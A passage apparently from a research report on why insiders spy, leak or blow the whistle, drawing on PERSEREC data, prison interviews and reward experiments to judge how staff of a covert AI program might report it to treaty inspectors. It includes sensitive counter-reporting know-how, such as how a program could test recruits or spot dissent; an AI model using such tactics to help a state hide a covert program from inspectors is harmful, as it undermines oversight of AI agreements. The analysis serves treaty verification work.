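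An engineer who fears what her program might do to the world has a motive closer to Abujihaad's devotion to a cause than to love of a homeland, though her cause is very different from his. The PERSEREC figures combine both motives under divided loyalties, so the growth of that category since 1990 is weak evidence that people like her are becoming more common.

### Why the 2008 and 2017 reports disagree

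In 2008 divided loyalty seemed to have overtaken money as the leading motive for espionage. PERSEREC reported that offenders since 1990 were more often naturalised citizens with foreign ties, and so more likely to act from divided loyalties. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, divided loyalty had been the only or main motive in about half of all cases since 1990, compared with fewer than one in five before. In 2017 Herbig found that money was again slightly more common.

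The new lead is one person, 25 to 24. If a coder had judged a single case differently, the two motives would have tied or switched places, so the 2017 figures don't support ranking one above the other. The fall in divided loyalties from about half of recent cases to 35 percent is larger and needs an explanation.

The main reason is that the recent group nearly doubled. Washingtonian magazine, describing what appears to be the 2008 study, reports that 37 Americans had been caught since 1990. By 2017 there were 67. Half of 37 is 18 or 19 people. If the coders didn't change their earlier judgments, only five or six of the 30 people added had divided loyalties as a strong motive.

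Many of the added cases involve offences that PERSEREC had rarely counted before. Classic espionage, the passing of defence secrets to a foreign government, made up about 95 percent of cases that began before 1990 and 78 percent of those since. The rest are leaks to the press, work as an unregistered foreign agent, export control breaches, and economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign state. Prosecutors brought more such cases after 2008. People who ship restricted technology abroad or sell a company's designs are often doing business, so money is probably a common motive among them.

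Herbig instead counts the wider definition among the reasons divided loyalties grew after 1990. She may be right about foreign agents, who are often plainly loyal to the other state. But loyalty's share fell as the definition widened, so the export and economic cases, or the leaks, probably outweighed the foreign-agent cases.

Washingtonian also reported that 74 percent of spies in the 1980s acted solely for money, but only one of the 37 since 1990 did. In the 2017 figures, money was the only motive for 26 people who began spying in the 1980s. They made up 35 percent of everyone who began in that decade and 76 percent of the 34 who had a single motive. The 74 percent was therefore probably a share of single-motive spies, and applying it to all spies roughly doubles the true figure. Spying solely for money since 1990 is also less rare than one case in 37, because the larger group in the 2017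 figures includes seven such cases.

### Volunteers, many of them unpaid

Of the 66 people who began spying since 1990 and for whom we know how they began, 39 (about 60 percent) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives brought in 11. Foreign officers therefore picked out only about one in four, so a covert AI program could not protect itself just by keeping its staff away from foreigners.

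Of the 50 recent spies whose payment status is known, 34 (68 percent) received nothing, compared with 35 percent of those who began before 1980. Across the whole database, 94 people received no money, but the authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and many of those 46 had hoped to be paid. Only 24 of the 94 went unpaid because they acted from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause, so the higher unpaid share among recent spies does not show a rise in unselfish spying.

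Since 1990, people volunteering to spy have most often contacted a foreign embassy. Thirteen did so, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassy entrances and tries to tap embassy telephones. Others used the internet. Some volunteers who thought they had reached a foreign government had reached the FBI. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked on the network that controls US military satellites, retired after the Air Force withdrew his access, and he took technical data with him. He sold two thumb drives of it for $5,000 to an undercover agent he believed represented China.

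An engineer in a covert AI program would run the same risk if she tried to reach a treaty inspectorate by herself. Her government could watch the inspectors' office, or have someone pose as an inspector to see who replied. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would help, because she would meet the inspectors at an address established by the treaty. An inspectorate would need to be easy to find and hard for the host government to impersonate, but the volunteer cases in the database suggest that it would not have to select and recruit its informants.

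Herbig's cases end in 2015, but a 2025 case follows the same pattern. In May of that year, US prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a civilian IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. They say that he made the first approach, citing his disagreement with the Trump administration, and that an FBI agent then posed as an official of that government.

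In PERSEREC's coding, disgruntlement usually means resentment over treatment at work, and divided loyalties require a commitment to another country or cause. Someone who reveals secrets because he objects to what his own government is doing may fit neither category. If an engineer exposed a covert AI program because it alarmed her, a coder would probably have to record her as disgruntled or as loyal to some other cause. The treaty drafters count on this motive, but PERSEREC has no separate heading for it, so its absence from the tables doesn't show that it is rare.

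### Convicted spies in Europe

Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, applied the method of the American studies to people convicted of spying on EU or NATO countries in Europe between 2010 and 2021, and found a similar profile. The spies were overwhelmingly male, mostly middle-aged, and mainly worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. Russia was behind far more of the cases than any other country, whereas American secrets since 1990 have gone to a wider range of recipients.

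The number of European cases is smaller still. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022), a notice about an earlier version of the work that Jonsson wrote with Jakob Gustafsson, counts 62 people in publicly known cases, 42 of whom were convicted. Jonsson called these cases the tip of an iceberg. According to PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, nearly two-thirds of the incidents were in the Baltic states and Poland.

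According to The Geopost, Estonia alone accounted for half of the total. The researchers thought this was because Estonia wanted to show that the threat was real and that it could catch and convict spies, rather than because the Baltic states were the main targets. Countries that prefer to expel spies quietly, or to hide how they found them, have fewer convictions.

In 2026 the same agency published a larger study, by Lindskog and colleagues, of 70 people convicted between 2008 and 2024. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the cases come from 20 countries. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, 47 of the 70 had links to Russia and more than half received money. An unofficial summary by Breached.company gives the number paid as 41, or 59 percent.

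That is nearly twice the American share of 32 percent since 1990, but the two figures measure different things. PERSEREC includes many people whom the FBI stopped before they were paid. Of the 50 recent Americans, 34 received nothing and 19 were stopped that early. If all 19 are among the 34, then 16 of the other 31 were paid, which is about half. This comparison is still rough, because some of the European convictions may also be for failed attempts, but it suggests that Europeans and Americans who succeed in passing information are paid about equally often.

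The Swedish researchers conclude that the European motives fit MICE, but that almost any motives would. The differences within Europe are more useful. According to Breached.company, loyalty to Russia matters most in the Baltic states, among people with cultural ties to it, while spies in Western Europe more often act for money or out of personal dissatisfaction. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who commented on the study for Science Norway, thinks money and excitement matter most and ideology matters less, because Russia's politics attract few people. The two views are compatible if loyalty depends on who is recruiting, since Russia can appeal to the loyalty of a Russian speaker in Estonia but has to offer a Norwegian something else.

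The mix of motives among a covert AI program's staff would then depend partly on where they come from and which governments want to know about the program. A rival state might find sympathisers among engineers with family there, but would have to pay the others. An international inspectorate has no diaspora, so it could not draw on this kind of loyalty.

Coercion has not been a strong motive for American spies since 1980, but it appears in the European cases. Russian intelligence used a fabricated rape allegation to force an Estonian officer into spying, according to Breached.company. Americans at home may be harder to threaten than Estonians visiting Russia.

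### Who is missing from the counts

Herbig is encouraged that long spying careers have become rarer. Among people who began before 1980, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 percent of those who began since 1990. But some of this decline arises because PERSEREC groups cases by the year the spying began, and a successful spy who began in 2010 would not have been in the data by 2015. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer who began working for Cuba in 1983 and recruited Ana Belén Montes the following year, was not publicly known as a spy until 2013.

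The figures leave out spies who haven't been caught, which could distort the figures for motive as well. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution. If spies with divided loyalties tend to last longer than those who spy for money, then divided loyalties are more common among recent spies than the figures suggest. But John Walker lasted 20 years and became a millionaire, so the uncaught spies could just as well be working for money.

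Prosecutors' choices also affect the totals. Since 2001 the US government has charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade, partly because that offence requires less proof of intent than espionage does. Since 2009 it has prosecuted leakers far more often than before. This is one reason a file that began with Cold War spies now includes Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. A motive may therefore become more common in the file because the Justice Department changed its policy, much as Estonia's total reflects its readiness to prosecute.

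None of these reports counts the insiders who kept their secrets, a problem called selection on the outcome. To find out how much a motive raises the risk, one would need to know how common it is among all insiders:

*risk for insiders with the motive ÷ average risk for all insiders = share of spies with the motive ÷ share of all insiders with the motive*

Money played some part in 55 percent of recent cases in PERSEREC's data, but the data don't include the share of all people with access to secrets who want more money. If that share were also 55 percent, the motive wouldn't help a security officer decide whom to watch. If it were only 10 percent, those people would be five and a half times as likely to spy as the average insider.

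## What interviews with convicted spies add

A database can record that a spy had debts or quarrelled with his boss, but it can't show why he sold secrets when colleagues with the same troubles did not. Several researchers have therefore questioned spies directly, usually in prison. The spies' answers describe how the decision looked to them, which newspapers and court files rarely do. But they gave these accounts after the event, and most had strong reasons to make excuses.

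### How the choice looked at the time

In the largest of these studies, Project Slammer, US intelligence agencies interviewed imprisoned American spies and gave them psychological tests. Wilder dates its start to 1983, while Charney and Irvin present it as a response to John Walker's arrest in 1985. The team began with 30 spies who agreed to many hours of questions, and also spoke to people who had known them. The study eventually covered more than 40 spies.

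The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), once secret, covers the project's early subjects, who were all men and had mostly volunteered to spy. In its account, a man about to spy thinks he is special and deserves better than he has. He doesn't think he is a bad person, and he believes that others often do the same thing. His options seem to narrow until espionage looks reasonable, and he can't see that it has any victims. When he works out how he might do it and finds the security rules easy to get round, he concludes that the information can't be very important.

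Almost all of these men first thought of spying after they had reached a position of trust. Screening them when they were hired could not have revealed an intention they did not yet have, so the Slammer team thought it more worthwhile to keep checking on staff after hiring. The leaders of a covert AI program would face the same limit, because some engineers who sincerely supported the project when they were chosen might change their minds years later.

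Aldrich Ames's own explanation, given to journalists in 1994 and quoted by Wilder, partly matches this picture. He remembered a busy and stressful time at work and at home, and called the decision "like a leap in the dark". He did not believe he had harmed the security of the United States. The KGB arrested the agents he had named, and all but one were executed. Ames said that the arrests amazed and shocked him, and that if he had foreseen them he would have withheld the names or passed them on one by one. Passing them on one by one would still have betrayed every agent, and would mainly have lowered his own risk of discovery. If he named the agents to protect himself, as Wilder thinks, their arrest can hardly have been a complete surprise.

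The stress that Ames described may have been real, but it does not show what he wanted. The historians Dylan, Gioe and Goodman consider money his main motive. His interviews also support the Slammer finding that spies felt regret only after arrest, and much more over their own suffering and their families' pain than over any damage to the country. A prisoner's account of how troubled he felt when he began spying may therefore partly reflect how he feels in prison.

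An internal memo, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988), records that the project's director wanted "subtle control" over other people's interviews with the same prisoners, because he feared that reporters and independent researchers would spoil his own. His concern was reasonable, since someone who tells his story repeatedly may settle on a version that listeners like. But such control would also have made it harder for outsiders to check the government's findings, and the memo did not settle how much of it would be legal.

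In another Slammer report, convicted spies described warning signs that their colleagues and supervisors could have noticed. According to *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (1994), in Harper's, a former counterintelligence official leaked the report because the CIA and other agencies seemed to be ignoring its lessons. He too revealed a secret, but apparently out of frustration that his colleagues were not doing their job, a motive that is hard to find in the Slammer profile.

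### A sense of failure or a damaged personality

Charney's study is much smaller than Slammer but goes deeper into each case. For *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010), he relied mainly on Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence specialist. He could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year. He also read published accounts of most other American cases.

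Charney concluded that a spy suffers from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". He thinks most of these men are essentially normal people who make a terrible choice under particular pressures. He does not think most insider spies are ideologues or psychopaths, or that they act mainly for money. In an interview with CBS News, he said the sense of failure coincides with a "perfect storm" of other misfortunes. *Dr. Charney Interviewed About NOIR in Psychology Today* reports that someone else might start drinking or attempt suicide, but the spy turns his self-loathing against his agency.

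He divides a spy's life into ten stages, listed on NOIR4USA, a website that presents his proposals. Early experiences sensitise the person, stress then builds up, and a crisis ends in the decision to spy. After recruitment come a stage of remorse, an active career, one or more periods of dormancy, the time before arrest, the arrest and its aftermath, and finally brooding in jail. Hanssen's career fits the idea of dormancy, since he spied for a total of nine years over a 21-year period. Only the first three stages concern why people start spying. Several of the later ones would not apply to an engineer who tells inspectors about a program once and has no handler afterwards.

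Terry Thompson, the CIA psychologist whose account of triggers Herbig uses, offers a reason why money might relieve a sense of failure. As Charney and Irvin summarise him, in a culture that equates success with wealth, a payment brings people prestige and flatters them, as well as helping them clear debts. If he is right, a researcher who codes one spy's motive as "money" and another's as "recognition" may be describing the same need. Thompson also suggests that the taste for risk that attracts people to intelligence work can lead them into bad financial decisions.

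The case of Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994, supports Thompson's idea but shows how hard it is to confirm. Wilder reports that Nicholson had a good career and a middle-class income, but felt humiliated because he had no savings and couldn't give his children a richer life. Ames's arrest did not deter him, because it showed him that the Russians had paid another CIA officer well for years, and he believed he was better at avoiding capture. He later wrote from prison that greed had never motivated him and that he had feared for his children's future. The letter is hard to accept as a full explanation, because while serving the same sentence he had his youngest son, then 22, collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials, for which the FBI arrested the son.

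Wilder puts more weight on personality than Charney does. She describes three personality types among self-interested spies. Psychopaths exploit others without remorse, narcissists feel entitled to special treatment and blame others when they don't get it, and immature people act on fantasies with little thought for the consequences. Her example of a psychopath is Walker, who recruited his brother and son and repeatedly offered his daughter money to spy, though she refused. Her example of a narcissist is Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel and had bragged to fellow students at Stanford that he worked for Mossad.

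The two approaches explain Hanssen very differently. Charney counts him among the spies driven by failure, while the psychologists who evaluated him for the official damage assessment found a mixture of psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent traits. Charney's account fits the family's finances before Hanssen started spying, when they were so short of money that his wife once broke into the children's piggy banks. The psychologists' account fits his breaking into his supervisor's computer. Hanssen claimed at different times that reading old case files had made him want to outdo earlier spies, and that he had played a small part in bringing down the Soviet Union. His letters to his handlers complain of loneliness and of their silence. They are more useful than his later statements because he wrote them before his arrest could affect what he said, though he was also trying to influence his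 handlers.

If Wilder's personality types explain most betrayals, careful psychological screening would let a covert program remove many of the riskiest people before they learned anything. If Charney is right, ordinary staff could become willing to give secrets away because of what happens to them at work, and screening would miss them.

Neither study can settle the question, because neither compared spies with similar people who stayed loyal. Wilder cautions that warning signs look obvious once we know that someone spied. Pollard's boasts at Stanford, for example, look ominous only because he later became a spy. Charney's theory lets each person define failure privately, so even a successful officer like Nicholson can count as a failure, and it is hard to imagine a spy whose life would contradict the theory. Charney was also working for the defence, which is why the three men talked to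 him so freely. They had reason to tell a story of private anguish, because it is more sympathetic than one of greed.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, try to combine personality and circumstances in one sequence. They reviewed case data on people who had harmed their organisations from inside, and arranged the common factors in four steps:

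1. **Predispositions.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a psychiatric disorder, difficulty getting on with others, a record of breaking rules, or contacts with hostile groups.
2. **Stressors.** Personal, professional or financial events put pressure on that vulnerability. A welcome change can also be a stressor if it takes effort to adjust to.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The strain becomes visible to colleagues, for example in arguments, absences or breaches of security rules.
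4. **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the signs, investigate badly, or react so harshly that the person becomes angrier.

The hostile act comes at the end, usually after some preparation. Shaw and Sellers think the risk grows as factors accumulate, roughly in this order. Very few employees show all of them, and a sensible manager or other steadying influence can still turn a person away from the act.

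The case of William Kampiles, Wilder's example of immaturity, fits the four steps. He joined the CIA in 1977 at 22, hoping to become a case officer, but the agency rejected him for the training and made him a watch officer. He despised the work and clashed with his supervisor. When he kept asking for a transfer, the CIA told him formally that he had to stay in the post for two years, which made him more resentful. He smuggled out a top secret manual for a spy satellite, partly to get his supervisor into trouble when somebody noticed it was missing. He resigned under pressure, and four months later he sold the manual to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000.

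Kampiles is a well-chosen case that makes the model look persuasive, but many young employees want a better job, resent being refused it and quarrel with their bosses. The statistics that Shaw and Sellers cite have the same limitation. In a 2010 analysis, 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over information. Bad experiences here include a poor performance review, trouble with colleagues or a stressful workplace, so a large majority of loyal employees might also qualify. The second figure would probably be higher in any case, because people hand over information after the first contact and so have had more time to have a bad experience.

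Of 24 convicted American spies in a 2010 study, 20 had drinking problems. But nine of the 24 said they drank more while they were spying, so their drinking may have been partly a result of the double life.

The evidence about employers comes mainly from attacks on computer systems. Shaw and Sellers report that 80 percent of the offenders in one study had already drawn their organisation's attention, and that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems. One chief information officer, dismissed for spying on executives' messages, attacked his former company several years later, which he blamed on rude treatment by security staff. Most people who lose their jobs do not attack their former employers, though, and sabotage differs from revealing a secret.

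Researchers have checked parts of the model against more cases. According to Herbig, a Carnegie Mellon University team compared computer sabotage with espionage in 2006 and found similar predispositions, stressful events and visible warning signs in both. In 2013 Shaw and colleagues developed scales for detecting anger and insider risk in employees' emails. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, from the British research centre CREST, describes some 20 years of development and review by researchers and practitioners. Analysts like the model because it matches what they see in their work, but one would expect that of a model built from such cases.

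Like MICE, the model is hard to test as a predictor of future spies because espionage is so rare. Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established", and they present the model as a way to prioritize employees who have already come to a security officer's attention.

### How common were the crises?

The prison studies give the impression that a crisis nearly always comes before espionage. In an appendix to her 2017 report, Herbig counted the crises that public sources record for all 209 people in PERSEREC's database. One person can appear in several rows.

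| Recorded before espionage began | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems during the previous six months** | | |
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed or a wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| **Immediate triggers** | | |
| Financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
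| Conflict at work or in private life | 16 | 8% |
| Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |

The coders found a trigger for at most 39 people, or 19 percent, far below the 92 percent with a bad experience at work in the 2010 analysis. The categories differ, since a conflict that seems to have set off the espionage is much rarer than a stressful job. Herbig also had no interviews and warns that much of the information is missing. Reporters are likely to mention a spy's debts but may never learn that his mother died. The 3 percent for bereavement is probably lower than the rate among ordinary middle-aged adults over six months, which suggests gaps in the record.

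Debt is the clearest pattern, but there is no comparable figure for loyal staff. The table also can't show whether Charney is right about private failure, because a man ashamed of his career may have no divorce or bankruptcy for a reporter to find.

### What a covert program would do to its staff

No published interview study covers people who worked on a covert AI program, so applying these findings to one is inference. The conditions described here are assumptions about how such a program would probably work.

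The leaders of a covert AI program would try to cut staff off from outsiders. The program might occupy a remote site, and employees could not discuss their work with old friends or former colleagues. After the Ames case, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees about what leads people to spy. Wilder reports that they ranked loneliness, anger, frustrated ambition and a lack of recognition above debt. These were opinions, probably influenced by the Ames case. Still, secrecy would create loneliness and a lack of recognition much more reliably than it would create debt. Isolation would also reduce the opportunity to reveal secrets, because an unhappy engineer on a closed site might have nobody to tell. The risk to the program could then be greatest during holidays, transfers and resignations, when staff regain contact with the outside world.

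Blocked publication could produce the kind of private failure that Charney describes. Suppose a researcher finds a better training method, has to keep it secret, and two years later sees a university group win acclaim for the same idea. Inside the program, a manager may take credit for her version, and she has no published paper to prove otherwise. Her colleagues might still think of her as well paid and successful. The program could partly compensate her with money, computing power or a senior title, but it could not give her a public reputation without revealing her work.

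Long hours would strain marriages, which creates a second danger for the program. The men in the Intelligence Community Staff's study often told people close to them what they were doing, so the researchers recommended former spouses, lovers and friends as sources for investigators. Walker's ex-wife reported him to the FBI after he stopped her support payments. If program staff confide in their partners, a bitter divorce could expose the program through someone who has no views about AI.

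An ordinary employer can move or dismiss an unhappy researcher. A covert program has worse choices, because a dismissed researcher still knows the secret and one who stays keeps her access to it. Forcing an unhappy researcher to stay could repeat the CIA's mistake with Kampiles. The program's leaders might do best to follow Wilder's advice to intelligence agencies by protecting the dignity of people who have to leave and helping them with money, counselling and a new job.

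But resentment would not necessarily lead to disclosure. The critical path covers sabotage, theft and violence as well as espionage, and an angry engineer might damage a training run or take the method to a rival company. Either act would hurt the program without making its existence public.

These studies are weakest on the insider treaty drafters most hope for, one who reports the program out of moral duty. Shaw and Sellers state that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile acts against their organisations, and Wilder leaves out people who spy from moral duty. An engineer with a happy marriage, good reviews and no debts might conclude that the program endangers everyone and decide to report it. The model would give her a low risk score. She would be hard to predict, but the program's security staff would also struggle to find her, even if they scanned every message on the site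 for anger.

She might still share one difficulty with the spies in Project Slammer. Some of them thought about confessing but didn't know how to approach the authorities, and even asking seemed too dangerous. The researchers suggested that the intelligence agencies consider an easier procedure for such people. The compulsory visits to inspectors that Baker and colleagues propose would spare the engineer this difficulty.

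## What studies of whistleblowers and leakers show

Research on whistleblowing usually concerns insiders who speak up because they think their employer is doing wrong, a group the espionage studies leave out. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected cases of such people, partly with AI agreements in mind, to help governments design an office that would attract reports of broken AI rules. Ethan Beri, of the University of Oxford, built the dataset, supervised by Mauricio Baker, who also led the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements.

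### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases since 1970 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They recorded 58 fields of data on each case, mainly from interviews and newspaper reports, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four in five of these insiders were mid-level staff or executives. Their average age was 45. Intelligence was the most common industry, with six cases, so the sample includes people who leaked state secrets.

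For each possible motive, Beri and Baker recorded whether it was present, absent or unclear. They preferred leaving a blank to guessing, and one person could have several motives. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as unselfish, so Beri and Baker drew on other people's accounts as well as the whistleblowers' own, and on the position of colleagues who could have reported the wrongdoing but did not.

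Many of the results are ranges because some entries are unclear. Ten of the 30 had a grudge, 11 did not, and 9 were unclear, so the share with a grudge is between 33 percent, if none of those 9 had one, and 63 percent, if all of them did.

At least 26 people (87 percent) had a moral motive. Money was a motive for 8 (27 percent), counting benefits from the person's own employer, such as the credit an auditor expects for finding a fraud. Only one (3 percent) clearly hoped to gain status. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted for money alone. Beri and Baker could rule out every motive except conscience for just two people, although the true number could be as high as 11.

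Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At least six unjustly lost their jobs and four received death threats. Before they reported, at least 43 percent feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they said. The true share of doubters is probably higher, because Beri and Baker could judge only 17 cases on this point and found such doubts in 12. An inspectorate that looked powerless might therefore deter people as much as a threatening employer. All 30 went ahead and reported, so the figures cannot show how many others stayed silent because of the same fears.

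Half of the 30 people studied first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported to outsiders. Reporting internally first would help a covert AI program protect itself, because an engineer who objects to her manager identifies herself before any inspector has heard of her.

### Drug company insiders and a large reward

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of how people behave when a reward is available. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and usually collects 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 people who had brought such cases against drug manufacturers and interviewed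 26 of them. The alleged frauds included overcharging government programs and promoting drugs for unapproved uses.

All 26 whistleblowers received money, with a median of $3 million, and all said the reward had not motivated them. Eleven cited their integrity, seven cited protecting the public, and seven cited bringing criminals to justice. Five said they had wanted to protect themselves because they feared that the fraud would come out and they would share the blame. Some gave more than one reason.

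Money is unlikely to explain why most of the 26 whistleblowers in the study first objected, though it may help to explain why they persisted with cases that took almost five years on average. Kesselheim and colleagues report that only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. The others came to it after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after friends or family encouraged them to sue. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally, which offered no reward. Readers may still doubt people who deny an interest in the money that made them rich, and the Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), a hostile commentary, dismisses the study as a summary of conversations.

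Most of the interviewees thought the payment had not made up for what they had gone through, and one said he "should have taken the bribe". Only 2 of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry afterwards, and 13 interviewees reported stress-related illness.

Of the 22 insiders, ten made their discovery soon after joining the company and six soon after a promotion. Many of those who spoke of justice were new employees who felt like outsiders. A covert AI program would run a similar risk whenever it hired or promoted someone, because a newcomer has not yet learned to treat the work as normal. An agreement could appeal to newcomers who fear blame, as five of the whistleblowers did, by punishing staff who knowingly took part and sparing those who reported early. A new engineer would then have a selfish reason to report the program as well as a moral one, but only if she believed it was likely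 to be exposed anyway.

### What payment does to reporting

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can watch what people do instead of asking them why they did it. The main worry about rewards is that payment weakens a person's moral reason to act, an effect called crowding out. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023) to support the claims that rewards increase reporting and that the evidence on crowding out conflicts. Wallmeier's paper mainly describes his own experiment, but it also summarises three earlier ones on rewards.

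Two of the studies were laboratory experiments. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands made people more likely to report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, had 471 participants play managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the rules to enlarge a fund that the employees shared, at the public's expense. An employee who reported this paid a fee of 5 units and, in some sessions, received a reward of 10. According to Wallmeier, the reward made employees more willing to report, and there was no evidence that it substantially crowded out their other motives.

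In the third experiment, payment had the opposite effect. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, worked with the Afghan Ministry of Education, which had a serious problem with absent teachers. In 2018, after surprise visits had recorded who was missing, callers phoned staff at 151 schools, and 2,040 people took part. The callers read each participant the names of ten colleagues, seven of whom had been absent during the visit, and asked whether each had been at work every day in the previous week.

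Fiorin randomly varied two things. Some participants were offered phone credit worth about $1.30 (two hours' pay) for each colleague they reported absent, while others were offered nothing. Separately, some heard that their answers would serve only an academic study, while others heard that the names might go to the ministry, which might punish the absentees. Nobody passed on any names, and the callers explained this at the end.

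When punishment seemed possible, 15 percent of unpaid participants reported a recent absence, but only 10 percent of those offered payment did. When there was no risk of punishment, payment raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent. The reward was therefore large enough to influence people, and some were willing to discuss colleagues for money. Fiorin concludes that they disliked taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 42 percent of staff thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69 percent thought paid reporting was. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most staff disapproved of it.

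The results may differ because the Afghan staff were informing on people they worked with every day, often in small communities, while the laboratory employees were reporting a stranger who played their boss. A covert AI program's staff would be somewhere in between. An engineer might be glad to see the program's leaders punished, but her report could also end her closest colleagues' careers or send them to prison. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, another experimental study, also found that rewards can discourage reporting in some contexts.

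All these experiments used small sums, and millions of dollars might overcome the reluctance. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of large American companies by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in which employees exposed 14 percent of frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act offered them no reward, and 41 percent where it did. The sectors may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

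Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, and suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than US financial regulators do. This requires an authority that can collect the penalties. A state running a covert program would be unlikely to pay someone for exposing it, so the other parties to the agreement would need to pay the informant themselves.

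Wallmeier's own experiment tested protection instead of payment. A manager could embezzle money, an employee who saw it could report it, and the manager then decided how far to trust the employee with money in a second game. Giving employees immunity and anonymity produced more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also more false reports. Managers were more willing to trust employees who had not reported them for embezzling. When protection deterred embezzlement, managers lost this way of learning whom to trust, and cooperation fell. The leaders of a covert program could use the same signal deliberately by committing a minor breach in front of a new recruit and waiting to see whether a complaint followed, though anonymous reporting would spoil that test.

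### People who leak state secrets

Leakers break the same secrecy rules as spies, often citing the same reasons as whistleblowers. In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), Wilder uses personality, crisis and opportunity to explain leaking as well as spying. She thinks technology has changed opportunity the most, since many newspapers and websites now invite anonymous submissions. Most leakers receive no money. Wilder thinks many want attention, and can enjoy fame or infamy even if they stay anonymous. A spy's handler discourages showing off, but leakers usually have no handler, and Wilder expects them to escalate until someone unmasks them.

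The evidence for this portrait is thin. Wilder calls the essay more provisional than her work on spies, and it contains no interviews with leakers. The research she cites on the appeal of attention concerns Facebook users and online relationships. She separates leakers from whistleblowers, who take their concerns through legal channels, and considers the difference psychological as well as legal. But an engineer in a covert program might have no legal channel, and going to the press would then make her a leaker by this definition, whatever her reasons.

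Two American cases show how hard it is to separate leakers' motives. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. At her court-martial she said she had hoped to start a public debate about the military and foreign policy. Her lawyers also described her isolation and her distress over her gender identity. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists files on mass surveillance in 2013. He told the Guardian that he wanted the public to know what the government was doing in its name and against it. The House intelligence committee rejected that account in 2016, and noted that managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he began copying files in bulk.

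In 2017, Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, mailed the news website The Intercept a report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems. According to the FBI's transcript of her interview, she could not see why the information was not public. She also complained that the televisions in her office showed Fox News.

All three gave a public reason for leaking, but a critic can argue in each case that some private unhappiness mattered more. Wilder's emphasis on attention fits Snowden, who revealed his name within days, better than Manning and Winner, who tried to stay anonymous, as Beri and Baker record. Winner leaked only a single document. Both attempts at anonymity failed, for reasons that would matter in a covert program. Manning confided in a stranger online, who reported her. The FBI found that only six people had printed the report Winner sent, and that one of them, Winner,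 had emailed The Intercept from a work computer.

### Whistleblowers and spies compared

The table compares the 30 well-known whistleblowers and the 26 from drug companies with the 67 Americans in Herbig's 2017 report who began spying since 1990. Each figure is the share of a group that had the motive, alone or with others.

| Motive | Well-known whistleblowers (30) | Drug company whistleblowers (26) | American spies since 1990 (67) |
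|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | 87–100% | Integrity 42%, public safety 27%, justice 27% | No category |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | No category | Not a reported theme | 45% |
| Money | 27% | None, by their own account | 55% |
| Grudge or disgruntlement | 33–63% | Not a reported theme | 30% |
| Status or recognition | 3–37% | Not a reported theme | 27% |
| Protecting oneself | 27–37% (protection or anonymity) | 19% (fear of sharing the blame) | No category |
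| Pleasing someone | No category | Not a reported theme | 33% |

Grudges appear to be at least as common among the well-known whistleblowers as among spies. The clearest differences are in money and moral conviction.

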